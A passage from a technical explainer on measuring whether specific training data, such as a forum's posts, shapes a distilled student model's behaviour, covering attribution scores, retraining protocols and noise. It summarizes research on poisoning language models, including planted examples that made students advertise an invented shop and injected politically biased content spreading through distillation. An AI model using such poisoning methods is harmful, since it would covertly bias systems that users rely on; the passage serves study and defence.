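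- add up the scores of the examples in the subset, which gives the method's prediction;
- retrain the model on the subset and measure the output.

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random. Suppose the method ranks five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Park and colleagues estimate the LDS with 100 to 500 retrained models.

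Scores for language models can be much lower than 0.8. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on random halves of a set of 4,656 text chunks. They averaged each measurement over five seeds to reduce noise. An influence-function method that averaged scores from ten models reached 0.464.

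For a chained claim, the tester draws the subsets D₁, …, Dₖ from the teacher's data but predicts and measures the student's behavior:

chained LDS = rank correlation between the predicted m(S) for D₁, …, Dₖ and the average measured m(S) for D₁, …, Dₖ.

Every measurement requires training a teacher on the subset, having it write a new corpus, filtering that corpus and training a student. The prompts, the filtering rule and the student's starting model stay the same throughout. A high LDS for the teacher's own answers cannot replace these measurements, because it doesn't measure the effects of filtering or of training the student.

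Drawing individual documents at random would test the claim about the forum poorly, because the number of forum posts would hardly vary. A random half of D would almost always contain between 930 and 1,070 of the 2,000 posts. It is better to include or exclude all the posts as one block, and to treat other groups, such as the reviews, the same way. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adapts the LDS to groups of training data in this way.

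Redundancy is a bigger problem for groups, because the LDS assumes that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives a small example with six subsets, four with outcome 1 and two with outcome 0. Sums of individual scores miss the interaction that separates them, while predicting each subset's outcome directly ranks them perfectly. Still, *Datamodels* (2022) found that sums of fitted weights predicted the results of retraining on random subsets almost perfectly, so additivity can be a very good approximation. But random subsets rarely leave out every copy of a redundant source, and a claim about a whole forum is about what happens when all the copies are removed.

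A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. A method could predict that students will recommend product X between 30 and 31 percent of the time, when the actual rates range from 10 to 50 percent, and still score a perfect 1 if it ranks the students correctly. The forum's owner would need the predicted and measured shares themselves to set a price.

### What two correlations guarantee

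A tester with good correlations for both halves of the pipeline may hope to skip the chained LDS. For each subset of the teacher's data there are three numbers: the method's prediction, the share of answers in the new corpus that mention product X, and the share of shopping questions that the new student answers with it. Call the correlation between the first two r₁₂, between the last two r₂₃, and between the prediction and the student r₁₃. Then

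r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂ · r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

If both links have a correlation of 0.8, the end-to-end correlation must be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are at 0.7, the lower limit is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the end-to-end correlation might not be positive. Two equal links must each exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive end-to-end correlation.

*When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. Rescale all three quantities to have mean 0 and variance 1, and split the prediction and the student's behavior into a part that follows the corpus measure and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

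prediction = r₁₂ · corpus + √(1 − r₁₂²) · A

student = r₂₃ · corpus + √(1 − r₂₃²) · B

Multiplying these and averaging gives r₁₃ = r₁₂ · r₂₃ + √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)) · corr(A, B). The correlation between the remainders cannot be below −1, which gives the bound. It can equal −1, so the two correlations alone cannot give a tighter bound.

The remainders can be exact opposites even in a fairly ordinary pipeline. Suppose every mention of product X in the corpus is either a passing mention in a forum post or a recommendation in a review. The numbers of passing mentions and recommendations vary independently and by equal amounts across the retrained pipelines. The student learns only from the recommendations, and the attribution method predicts the number of passing mentions perfectly. For any given total, more passing mentions mean fewer recommendations, so the remainders have a correlation of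 −1. The total number of mentions then has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the prediction and the student's behavior, but the prediction has no correlation with the behavior.

If the remainders are unrelated, the end-to-end correlation is the product of the two links, or 0.64 for two links at 0.8. *When is correlation transitive* shows that the product is also the average over all equally likely arrangements of the three quantities. The product is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else about the pipeline, but a tester usually knows more, such as which kinds of answers the posts affect. Measuring the teacher separately adds a third link, and three links at 0.8 don't guarantee a positive end-to-end correlation, since it can be as low as −0.35.

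The bound also holds for rank correlations, but all the correlations must describe the same set of pipelines. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers how to connect variables measured in different studies, a common problem when assembling a chain from published results. If one team varied the teacher's data and another edited corpora by hand, their correlations come from different populations, and even the guarantee of 0.28 may fail.

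### What a link test can settle

Link tests are still worth running first, because testing the last link requires no new teacher and a failed test can show where the chain breaks. Suppose the developer trains a student on answers from a teacher that never recommends product X, and the student still recommends it 40 percent of the time. The preference very probably comes from the student's own pretraining, so there is little reason to train a new teacher. If the teacher's unfiltered answers differ between the arms but the filtered ones don't, the effect disappears at the filter.

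A failed link refutes the whole claim if no test of the corpus could reveal whether the teacher trained on the posts. In that case, no test of a student that learned only from that corpus could reveal it either, so the posts would have no effect on the student's behavior. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, because processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Jagielski and colleagues apply the theorem to distillation, where attacks that try to identify a teacher's training data can be no more powerful on the student than on the teacher.

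"No test" is a demanding condition, and a search for the product's name falls far short of it. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether a particular photograph of a red parrot was in a teacher's training set, using only a student's predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten were birds. Most of the others showed different things in similar red hues, which the teacher treated as slightly birdlike because it had trained on the parrot photograph. Searching only the bird pictures would have missed most of the parrot's influence.

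The same paper also reports that its attack on finished students worked better than its attack on the labels those students had learned from. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible attack on the labels, because the paper's label attack was probably not the best possible. Training the student seems to have made the information easier to extract. So a tester who finds no difference between two corpora may have used too weak a test.

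The inequality is also little help in estimating the size of the effect on behavior. Suppose 6 percent of a corpus of 10,000 answers mention product X when the teacher saw the posts, and 5 percent when it did not. The counts would be about 600 and 500, and chance typically shifts each by just over 20. Someone who knew only the count could correctly guess whether the teacher had seen the posts nearly 99 percent of the time. The extra mentions might still have no effect on the student, or they might push it past a threshold and raise its rate of recommending X by 40 percentage points. The inequality caps the difference between the average recommendation rates, but when the best guess is right 99 percent of the time, that cap is 98 points.

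## Retraining the whole pipeline, step by step

Full-chain retraining means rebuilding the whole pipeline without the forum posts. The work is mostly repetition, but the tester has to make the important choices before the first training run.

### The protocol

1. Fix the claim and the measurement. The tester writes down which posts the claim covers, which shopping questions the students will answer, what counts as recommending product X, and how large a drop would support the claim. This rules out a difference that turned up only because someone tried many measurements. With 20 independent measurements and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.
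2. Build three versions of the teacher's training set: all of D, D without the 2,000 posts, and D without 2,000 randomly chosen documents of a similar kind. The random removal is the matched control. It rules out the possibility that losing any 2,000 such documents would have had the same effect.
3. Train several teachers on each version, with the same settings and different seeds. Several students of a single teacher are not enough, because they all share whatever was unusual about that teacher.
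4. Give every teacher the same prompts and sampling settings, and apply the same filtering rule to all the answers. Any difference between the corpora then comes from the teachers or from chance in the sampling.
5. Train students on each corpus, from the same starting model and with the same procedure.
6. Ask every student the shopping questions, average the results within each arm, and compare the arms.

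Suppose the students recommend product X 40 percent of the time with all the data, 38 percent after the random removal and 28 percent after the posts are removed. Removing the posts lowered the rate by 12 points, while removing other documents like them lowered it by 2, so about 10 points are due to something particular to these posts.

The questions in step 1 need to have several products as reasonable answers, so that a preference for product X can show. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which studied whether software agents inherit a habit of deleting things, similarly used 100 tasks for which both a destructive and a harmless action were plausible. It also helps to decide in advance how small a difference will count as none. Tang and colleagues did this when they checked whether a word filter had removed references to animals from their students'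 training text. They set a margin of 0.25 percentage points before the check, and the gap between students and controls was about 0.2 points.

In step 2, the tester has to decide whether copies and quotations of the posts count as the posts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) faced a similar choice in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, when they retrained GPT-2 without particular Wikipedia passages, each ending in a name such as "United States of America". They deleted the passage but left the name wherever else it occurred, because they wanted the effect of that passage alone. The forum claim could cover copies and quotations or only the original posts, but a repost left in D by accident would weaken the test. The posts must also stay out of every later stage of the teacher's training.

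Reusing the original student as the full-data arm would save money but could distort the comparison. Software and hardware may have changed since that student was trained. When Tang and colleagues retrained two variants of Pythia-160M, they also retrained the standard version so that they could compare models from the same training environment. Also, people probably complained about this student because it recommended product X unusually often. If students from this pipeline average 34 percent and this one happened to reach 40, a new student would be expected to recommend the product less even with every post still in place.

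The same filtering rule can remove very different amounts of text from different arms. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a screen for animal words removed about 25% of the text written by students of animal-loving teachers and about 4% of the text written by the controls. A tester should report how many answers survived in each arm. If the numbers differ a lot, training an extra set of students on equally large corpora would show whether corpus size affects the result.

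### A complete example from 2023

In 2023, Jagielski and colleagues retrained a whole distillation pipeline many times to test whether a student model reveals its teacher's training records. Their models were tiny by current standards.

They started from an existing method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the model under attack, on random halves of the data, so about half of them train on any given record. The attacker collects the score each shadow model gives the record's correct label, then fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest. If the attacked model's score is more likely under the first curve, the attacker guesses that the model trained on the record.

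"End-to-End LiRA" extends this to distillation. The attacker trains shadow teachers on random halves of the teacher data, has each one label the student's inputs, and trains a shadow student on those labels. The attacker then fits the bell curves to the shadow students' scores. Jagielski and colleagues also tried "Transfer LiRA", which needs less computation. It fits the curves to the shadow teachers' scores and applies them to students. This relies on students and teachers making similar predictions, whereas the end-to-end version accounts for how distillation affects the traces a record leaves.

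They used four standard datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Model | Teacher's records | Student's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 30,000 | 14,725 |
| WikiText103 | Wikipedia articles | GPT-2 design with 4 layers and an embedding size of 256 | 500,000 | The remainder |
| Purchase100 | Shopping records | Network with one hidden layer of 256 units | 20,000 | 20,000 |
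| Texas100 | Hospital records | Network with one hidden layer of 512 units | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Unless the paper states otherwise, Jagielski and colleagues calibrated the attacks with 100 shadow models. They ran the attacks on more than 1,000 models, so they could report an accuracy for each record, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

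On average, the attack was less accurate against students than against teachers, but the drop varied widely between records. For 5 percent of the records, distillation lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on Purchase100 and 4 points on Texas100. Other records became much harder to detect. Records that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student, but the relationship was too loose to predict the result well for any single record.

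A second experiment stopped before training the student and tested whether the teacher's labels for the student's inputs reveal the teacher's training data. It used 4,000 shadow models and left out WikiText103 because of the computation required. For each record in the teacher's data, the attack fitted a pair of bell curves to the scores of each input in the student's data, then combined the evidence from all the inputs.

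On CIFAR-10, this attack did no better than chance until Jagielski and colleagues made two changes. If the teacher's record was a bird, they used the teacher's bird score for each of the student's pictures instead of the score for the picture's own label. They also kept only the ten pictures whose scores differed most between teachers trained on the record and teachers trained without it. The improved attack identified one in 1,000 of the teacher's training images while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 others. That is weak overall, but accuracy reached 78 percent for a yellow car, 74 percent for a yellow truck and 73 percent for the red parrot described earlier. A full-chain test doesn't require finding such traces, because the tester measures the student's behavior directly.

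Similarity between the two datasets made the traces stronger. Jagielski and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 before splitting it. When they put near-duplicates back, the attack on the teacher's labels became more accurate for images with a near-copy among the student's inputs. In a text pipeline, prompts adapted from the forum might likewise draw out more of what the teacher learned there, which is a reason to use the developer's actual prompts.

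The distillation temperature, which divides the teacher's scores before they become probabilities, had a mild effect. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely labels more weight. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 reduced the share of training records that the attack identified by a factor of about four, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, while the students' accuracy stayed about the same. A tester who let the temperature differ between arms could mistake its effect for an effect of the data.

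This much retraining was practical because the models were small. One ResNet-9 trains in under 15 seconds, and the CIFAR-10 results took fewer than 30,000 models and less than one GPU-week (one graphics processor running for a week). The Purchase100 and Texas100 results took 8,000 models and less than a GPU-week each. Retraining language-model pipelines thousands of times would take far more compute.

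### Why random halves are efficient, and what they measure

Removing records one at a time requires a new model for every record. Tiwari and colleagues studied 50 passages, so they had to train 50 reduced models for each seed, plus one on all the data. If each model instead trains on a random half of the data, every model provides information about every record. For example, if 100 teachers each train on a random half of 30,000 images, about 50 teachers will have seen any given image and about 50 won't have, so the same 100 runs give an estimate for each of the 30,000 images.

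Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used the same idea to define counterfactual memorization. For a training document x and a random subset S of the training data,

mem(x) = E[M(model trained on S, x), given that S contains x] − E[M(model trained on S, x), given that S does not contain x].

M is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. A document has a high score if models predict it well only when they have trained on it.

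For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. One of many near-identical articles about stock options scored 0.036, since a model trained without it would have learned nearly the same text from the others.

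They also define counterfactual influence, in which M measures the model's performance on text other than x. End-to-End LiRA uses the same division into models with and without a record, but it compares students of the teachers that trained on S. For the forum claim, x would be the whole block of 2,000 posts and M would be the share of shopping questions that the student answers with product X.

Even then, the random-half design would measure the effect of removing the posts when half of everything else is missing too, rather than Δ(R), the effect of removing them from the full dataset. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing memorization in language models, makes this point for the simplest version of the design, which trains one model on a random half and another on the rest. Comparing the two gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect of including a document "at inclusion rate one half".

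When sources interact, the measured effect of each one depends on the inclusion rate. Suppose students recommend product X 15 percent of the time without a preference for it and 40 percent with one. If either the posts or the reviews alone can create the preference, removing the posts from the full data has no effect, because the reviews remain. In a random-half design that includes or excludes each source as a block, the reviews are missing half the time. Adding the posts raises the recommendation rate by 25 percentage points when the reviews are missing and by nothing when they are present, so the average effect is 12.5 points.

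Now suppose the preference needs both sources. Removing the posts from the full data then lowers the rate by 25 points. With random halves, the posts matter only when the reviews are present, so the average effect is again 12.5 points. The design gives the same estimate in both cases, although the correct values for the actual pipeline are 0 and 25.

Including each source 90 percent of the time would bring the estimates to 2.5 and 22.5 points, much closer to the right answers. But then only one run in ten would lack the posts, so the average without them would come from few students.

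For a single claim, the three-arm protocol is therefore the better choice. Random inclusion becomes more useful when there are many possible sources. With 40 sources, 80 pipelines would give about 40 runs with each source and 40 without it. Removing each source separately, with 40 runs per arm and a shared full-data arm, would take 1,640 pipelines. The estimates from the 80 pipelines would be noisier because the other 39 sources also vary between runs, but they could be used to choose a few claims for separate removal tests.

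### What the 2023 experiment could not show

Jagielski and colleagues trained students on the teacher's soft labels for fixed inputs, even for Wikipedia text, so removing a record from the teacher's training data could not change the wording of the student's training text or which answers passed a filter. The effect of a single record on a teacher and its student might also differ in much larger models.

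They measured whether a record was detectable, not how much it changed a chosen behavior. Detection depends on the size of a shift relative to the ordinary variation between students. Suppose the posts raise the average rate of recommending product X from 28 to 40 percent, and students of the same pipeline vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who knew one student's rate could guess whether its teacher had seen the posts with about 73 percent accuracy. The accuracy would be the same if the posts raised the rate from 28 to 28.12 percent and the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, though the forum's owner could hardly ask for much money for such a small effect.

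### Language-model pipelines in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments do measure a chosen behavior in language models. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted examples in a teacher's fine-tuning data could make its student advertise an invented shop called Gibble. They fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks, had it write answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and trained the student, Gemma2-2B, on those answers. They ran this pipeline with and without the planted examples.

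In one version, 50 planted examples covered a variety of tasks. In the other, all 25 planted examples were for one target task, summarizing product reviews. The table gives the share of answers that advertised Gibble, averaged over three runs, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Planted examples | Test questions | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, various tasks | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% (±5.2) | 73.6% (±4.0) |
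| 50, various tasks | Tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% (±2.8) | 33.4% (±6.1) |
| 25, one task | The target task | 69.4% (±9.8) | 76.9% (±7.2) |
| None | All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Even with only three runs, this convincingly shows that the planted examples caused the advertisements. The experiment had no arm with the same number of harmless examples added, but it hardly needed one, since ordinary examples would not teach a model to recommend a shop that doesn't exist. A test of the forum claim does need that control, because Product X is real and people outside the forum praise it too.

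Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that students amplify the teacher's bias. On unfamiliar tasks, the student was much more biased than the teacher, so a tester who checked only the teacher would have badly underestimated the effect on the student. But on the target task, the difference between them is within the spread between runs. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text raised the advertising rate by up to 4 percent.

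Planting data and removing it involve the same two arms, one with the data and one without. But Chaudhari and colleagues designed their planted examples to have an effect, and drew the prompts for them from the kinds of questions the student's developer would later ask the teacher.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, show how much that second choice matters. They trained models on data with planted content, for example to make a model comment favorably on Donald Trump, and had them answer general-purpose prompts. The models showed the planted behavior strongly when asked about the planted topic, but the planted content appeared in less than 0.1 percent of the synthetic text, probably because so few prompts concerned that topic. In the four combinations of topic and prompt collection the researchers examined, the share of such prompts was between 0.00 and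 0.24 percent. The content spread much more when the researchers embedded it in training examples about unrelated things.

If 0.1 percent of a developer's prompts were about shopping, a corpus of 15,000 answers would contain about 15 in which the teacher might recommend product X. A full-chain test might then find no effect, even if the forum data had made the teacher strongly favor the product. That result would be correct for this pipeline, but another developer who asked the same teacher for more shopping advice could get a different one.

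Tang and Yen changed what the teacher's data recommended instead of adding or removing data. Their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers trained on the same 22 scenarios with opposite endings, so each serves as a matched control for the other. With Qwen3-32B, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25 percent of the test scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56 percent, compared with 51 percent for the unmodified model. Their students differed in the same direction. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the teachers were almost as far apart, at 21 and 48 percent. Granite students of the Qwen teachers had differed, but Granite students of the Mistral teachers barely did, so a large change in the teacher can evidently fail to reach a particular student.

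They also trained a teacher on scenarios in the same format but with no lesson about harm. It avoided harm about as often as the unmodified model, but they did not train any students on its answers. The comparison between the two opposed teachers is still sound, but it is less clear how much of each student's difference from the students of the unmodified model came from the lesson, and how much came from fine-tuning the teacher on such scenarios at all.

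Tang and colleagues ran a test closer to the removal described in the forum claim. They started with about 8,000 synthetic documents on unrelated topics, with added sentences that presented bears as a favorite animal. They deleted those sentences from 50, 75, 87.5 or 100 percent of the documents, trained five teachers on each version for 750 updates each, and distilled each teacher into two students. All teachers and students were Pythia-160M models. Control students again learned from placebo teachers.

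The students' preference for bears fell steadily as more of the sentences were deleted, and almost vanished when none were left. The teachers' preference changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still had the sentences. Someone who deleted half of the sentences and tested only the teacher would have concluded that the deletion did almost nothing, even though its students' preference had already weakened.

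The position of the sentences also mattered. Teachers whose documents mentioned bears near the beginning preferred bears about as strongly as teachers whose documents mentioned them near the end, but the first group passed much less of that preference on to their students. A matched control for the forum posts should therefore resemble them in layout and style as well as in number and topic.

These experiments had no control arm that removed the same number of unrelated sentences, so they do not separate the effect of losing the bear sentences from the effect of shortening the documents. The distillation was also on-policy, so the experiments could not show how removing some of a teacher's training data changes the text it writes, or how a filter would then affect that text.

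## How random variation can hide or imitate an effect

Chance differences between runs can hide a real effect of the posts or look like one when the posts did nothing. The tester needs to know how large these differences usually are and which extra runs make them smaller.

### Three sources of noise

Within one arm, write a student's rate of recommending product X as

m = μ + T + C + S.

Here μ is the arm's true average, and T, C and S are random deviations from it with mean zero and variances σT², σC² and σS². T comes from the teacher's training, C from sampling a particular corpus from that teacher, and S from the student's own training and chance in its answers to the test questions. All three are measured in the students' recommendations, so σT is large only if differences between teachers carry over to their students. With 1,000 questions and a rate near 40 percent, chance in the answers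 has a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose an arm has a teachers, b corpora per teacher and c students per corpus. Its mean then contains the average of a independent values of T, ab values of C and abc values of S. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so

variance of the arm's mean = σT²/a + σC²/(ab) + σS²/(abc).

If the two arms are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

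In a hypothetical experiment, scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across teachers, 1 across corpora from the same teacher and 3 across students trained on the same corpus. If each arm has four teachers, two corpora per teacher and three students per corpus, its mean has a variance of 4/4 + 1/8 + 9/24 = 1.5. The difference between two such arms has a variance of 3, so its standard error is 1.73 points. If each arm still has 24 students but only one teacher and one corpus, the variance of its mean is 4 + 1 + 9/24 = 5.375, and the standard error of the difference rises to 3.28 points.

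| Teachers × corpora × students, per arm | Students per arm | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 24 | 24 | 3.28 points |
| 1 × 1 × unlimited | Unlimited | 3.16 points |
| 4 × 2 × 3 | 24 | 1.73 points |
| 24 × 1 × 1 | 24 | 1.08 points |

Even with an unlimited number of students from one teacher, the standard error stays above 3 points, because all the students share the same teacher noise. With 24 students, the estimate is most precise when each student has its own newly trained teacher, but training a teacher usually takes far more resources than training a student.

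The weakness of the design with one teacher is also easy to miss. If a tester treats the 24 students as independent, the standard error reflects only the spread between them and comes to √(2 × 9/24) = 0.87 points, about a quarter of the true figure. Two arms with identical data would then look significantly different about 60 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

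The tester can avoid this problem simply by averaging all the students of each teacher into one number, then comparing the arms using those numbers. With four teachers per arm and a standard error of 1.73 points, the 95 percent margin is about 4.2 points either way. That is wider than twice the standard error because four numbers per arm give only a rough estimate of the spread. With this margin, the tester could clearly distinguish a 10-point effect from random variation, but not a 3-point effect.

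### A measurement of student noise

Real values of σS can be as large as the invented one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek, using worked solutions, almost all of them written by other models. They trained one configuration three times on the same corpus, changing only the seed. Its scores on a Greek reasoning test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The corpus was fixed, so this spread contains no teacher noise or sampling noise.

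They ran this check late. Accuracy had not improved after fine-tuning, and they had spent several weeks blaming the corpus and building five more. The differences they had been interpreting between corpora and between training schedules were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds.

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also point out that the results look more like an occasional failure than even scatter, since two runs nearly agree and one scored far lower. Suppose one student in three scores 8 points low. With three students per arm and identical data, the arms would differ by more than 5 points in about one comparison in five, because one arm would by chance have at least two more failures than the other.

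The amount of noise also depends on what the tester measures. The same three models barely differed in the language of their reasoning, which was almost always Greek. Likewise, a pipeline's students could vary widely in how often they recommend product X but little in how often they mention it.

To plan the number of runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula. Detecting a difference Δ at the 5 percent level with 90 percent probability takes about

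n = 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

runs per arm, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

The formula also works for whole pipelines if every run has its own teacher, corpus and student. With the invented figures, σ is √(4 + 1 + 9) = 3.7 points. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about three pipelines per arm, though the formula underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take 33 per arm, and an effect of 1 point nearly 300.

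### Small effects in single models

Research on single models shows that attribution methods can appear no better than random when the effect is much smaller than the noise. The extreme case is leave-one-out retraining, in which the experimenter removes one training example and trains again. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared nine attribution methods by how well they predict the result. They found that every method did better than random for logistic regression, but rated every method "similar to random" for neural networks.

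The methods may not work on neural networks, or the networks' results may have been too noisy for any prediction to match. Retraining a neural network with a different seed produces a different model, whereas logistic regression has essentially one best solution, so retraining it gives nearly the same model each time.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this second explanation on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed one example at a time, retrained with many seeds, and compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows an example's effect through every training step. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose steadily as they averaged over more seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". This is convincing for their network,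 but it doesn't show that noise accounts for all the poor results in *dattri*, which came from other models and mostly other methods.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a similar test on a language model. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and chose 50 at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, which makes 2,550 runs. They measured how much each removal changed the model's loss on 487 other passages, averaged over seeds. Scores from their attribution method had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with these changes, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method.

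So the effects of removing one passage in a thousand are measurable with enough runs. The reported 95 percent interval for the first correlation, 0.385 to 0.408, is probably too narrow. Li and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 487 test passages, but they scored all of them with the same 2,550 models, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of seeds and removed passages. An interval calculated from 24 students who share a teacher has the same problem.

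*f-INE* (2025) treats data as more influential the easier it is to guess, from one model's result, whether that model was trained with or without the data. If the results of many models trained each way form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations is enough to describe how easy the guess is. In the invented pipeline, an effect of 12 points would score 12/3.7 = 3.2. Like the accuracy of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks, this score depends on the noise as well as the size of the effect, so it cannot replace Δ(R).

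Measuring this score directly takes hundreds of retrainings with the data and hundreds without. *f-INE* instead estimates it from gradients collected during a single run, treating successive points in training as substitutes for separate runs. In one test, the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B included 50 added instructions biased against Joe Biden. *f-INE* placed over 60 percent of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44 percent for LESS, an existing method. Across three training runs, its scores also varied 64 percent less than those of LESS, relative to their size. Stable scores can still be consistently wrong, so a tester needs retrained models to check them.

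### How noise weakens a correlation

Noise also distorts the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between an attribution method's predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets. Even a method that perfectly predicts each subset's average result will score below 1 if the tester estimates those averages from a few noisy runs.

Vary and colleagues work out by how much. Let F be the true average result for a subset, and suppose the tester estimates it from R retrained models. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance between reruns on the same data divided by the variance of F across subsets. Averaging over R runs leaves noise with a variance of λ/R times the signal's variance. This noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it does not change their covariance with the measurements. It does multiply the variance of the measurements by 1 + λ/R. A correlation is the covariance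 divided by both standard deviations, so a true correlation ρ becomes

measured correlation = ρ/√(1 + λ/R).

This holds exactly for the ordinary correlation. Vary and colleagues convert the result to a rank correlation by assuming bell-shaped distributions, and in 220 settings the conversion was off by less than 0.006 on average.

They estimated λ from 28,000 models, each retrained on a random half of the training data. The table shows their median ratios and what the formula gives for a true correlation of 0.5.

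| Model and data | λ | Measured with 1 seed | Measured with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on photographs, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| BERT on question–answer pairs, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The fine-tuned models all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of their lower noise. But λ also depends on how much the data changed. Replacing half of the training set changes the results far more than removing one forum, so these ratios can't be assumed to apply to the claim about product X. For tiny changes, λ can be very large. At λ = 99, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.09 with one seed per subset, and the tester would need about 420 seeds per subset to measure 0.81. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern with their concrete data.

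Instead of averaging the noise away, Vary and colleagues estimate it and subtract it:

1. Retrain on each subset at least twice, with different seeds.
2. Calculate the variance between the reruns of each subset and average it over all subsets. This estimates the noise.
3. Average the reruns of each subset and calculate the variance of these averages across subsets. It contains the signal plus 1/R of the noise.
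4. Subtract 1/R of the noise, and use the remaining variance to calculate the correlation.

Suppose each subset has two reruns, the variance between reruns is 8, and the variance of the subset averages is 10. The signal's variance is then 10 − 8/2 = 6. Correcting for this noise raises a measured correlation of 0.5 to 0.5 × √(10/6) = 0.65.

The method saves retraining runs because it needs fewer seeds per subset. Plain averaging needs many seeds to reduce the bias, so a fixed number of runs covers few subsets from which to calculate a correlation. With the correction, two seeds remove most of the bias, and the remaining runs can cover more subsets. Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score at the same accuracy with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

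They also correct a bias from using few subsets. With bell-shaped data and a true rank correlation of 0.5, four subsets would give 0.41 on average and 32 would give 0.49. With this correction, four subsets were enough to estimate the score for the photographs to within about 3 percent, but that accuracy relies on averaging over 2,000 test images. The claim about product X concerns one behavior, and a correlation calculated from four points for one behavior would be almost worthless, even after correction.

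### When reruns share a teacher

The correction assumes that the reruns of each subset are independent. It fails if a distillation pipeline trains only one teacher per subset and then several students on that teacher's corpus, because the students share the random variation in the teacher and the corpus.

Suppose the noise variances are still the invented values of 4 for teachers, 1 for corpora and 9 for students. Suppose also that the pipeline's true average has a variance of 4 across changes to the data, and that an attribution method's predictions have a true correlation of 0.8 with those averages.

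With one teacher, one corpus and three students per subset, the averages have a variance of 4 + 4 + 1 + 9/3 = 12, and the measured correlation is 0.8 × √(4/12) = 0.46. Students of the same subset differ only through their own training, so the tester estimates the noise variance as 9 and subtracts 9/3 = 3, leaving a supposed signal variance of 9 instead of the true 4. The "corrected" correlation is therefore only 0.8 × √(4/9) = 0.53, and training more students would not raise it.

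The tester would also estimate λ as 9/9 = 1, when the true value for complete reruns of the pipeline is 14/4 = 3.5. Mistaking teacher noise for an effect of the data would make the attribution method look mediocre and the experiment look fairly precise.

Two complete reruns per subset solve the problem. Each has its own teacher, corpus and student, so the variance between reruns is 14. The averages have a variance of 4 + 14/2 = 11, and subtracting 7 leaves the correct 4. The corrected correlation is then 0.8, apart from error due to the limited number of subsets.

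### Giving both arms the same luck

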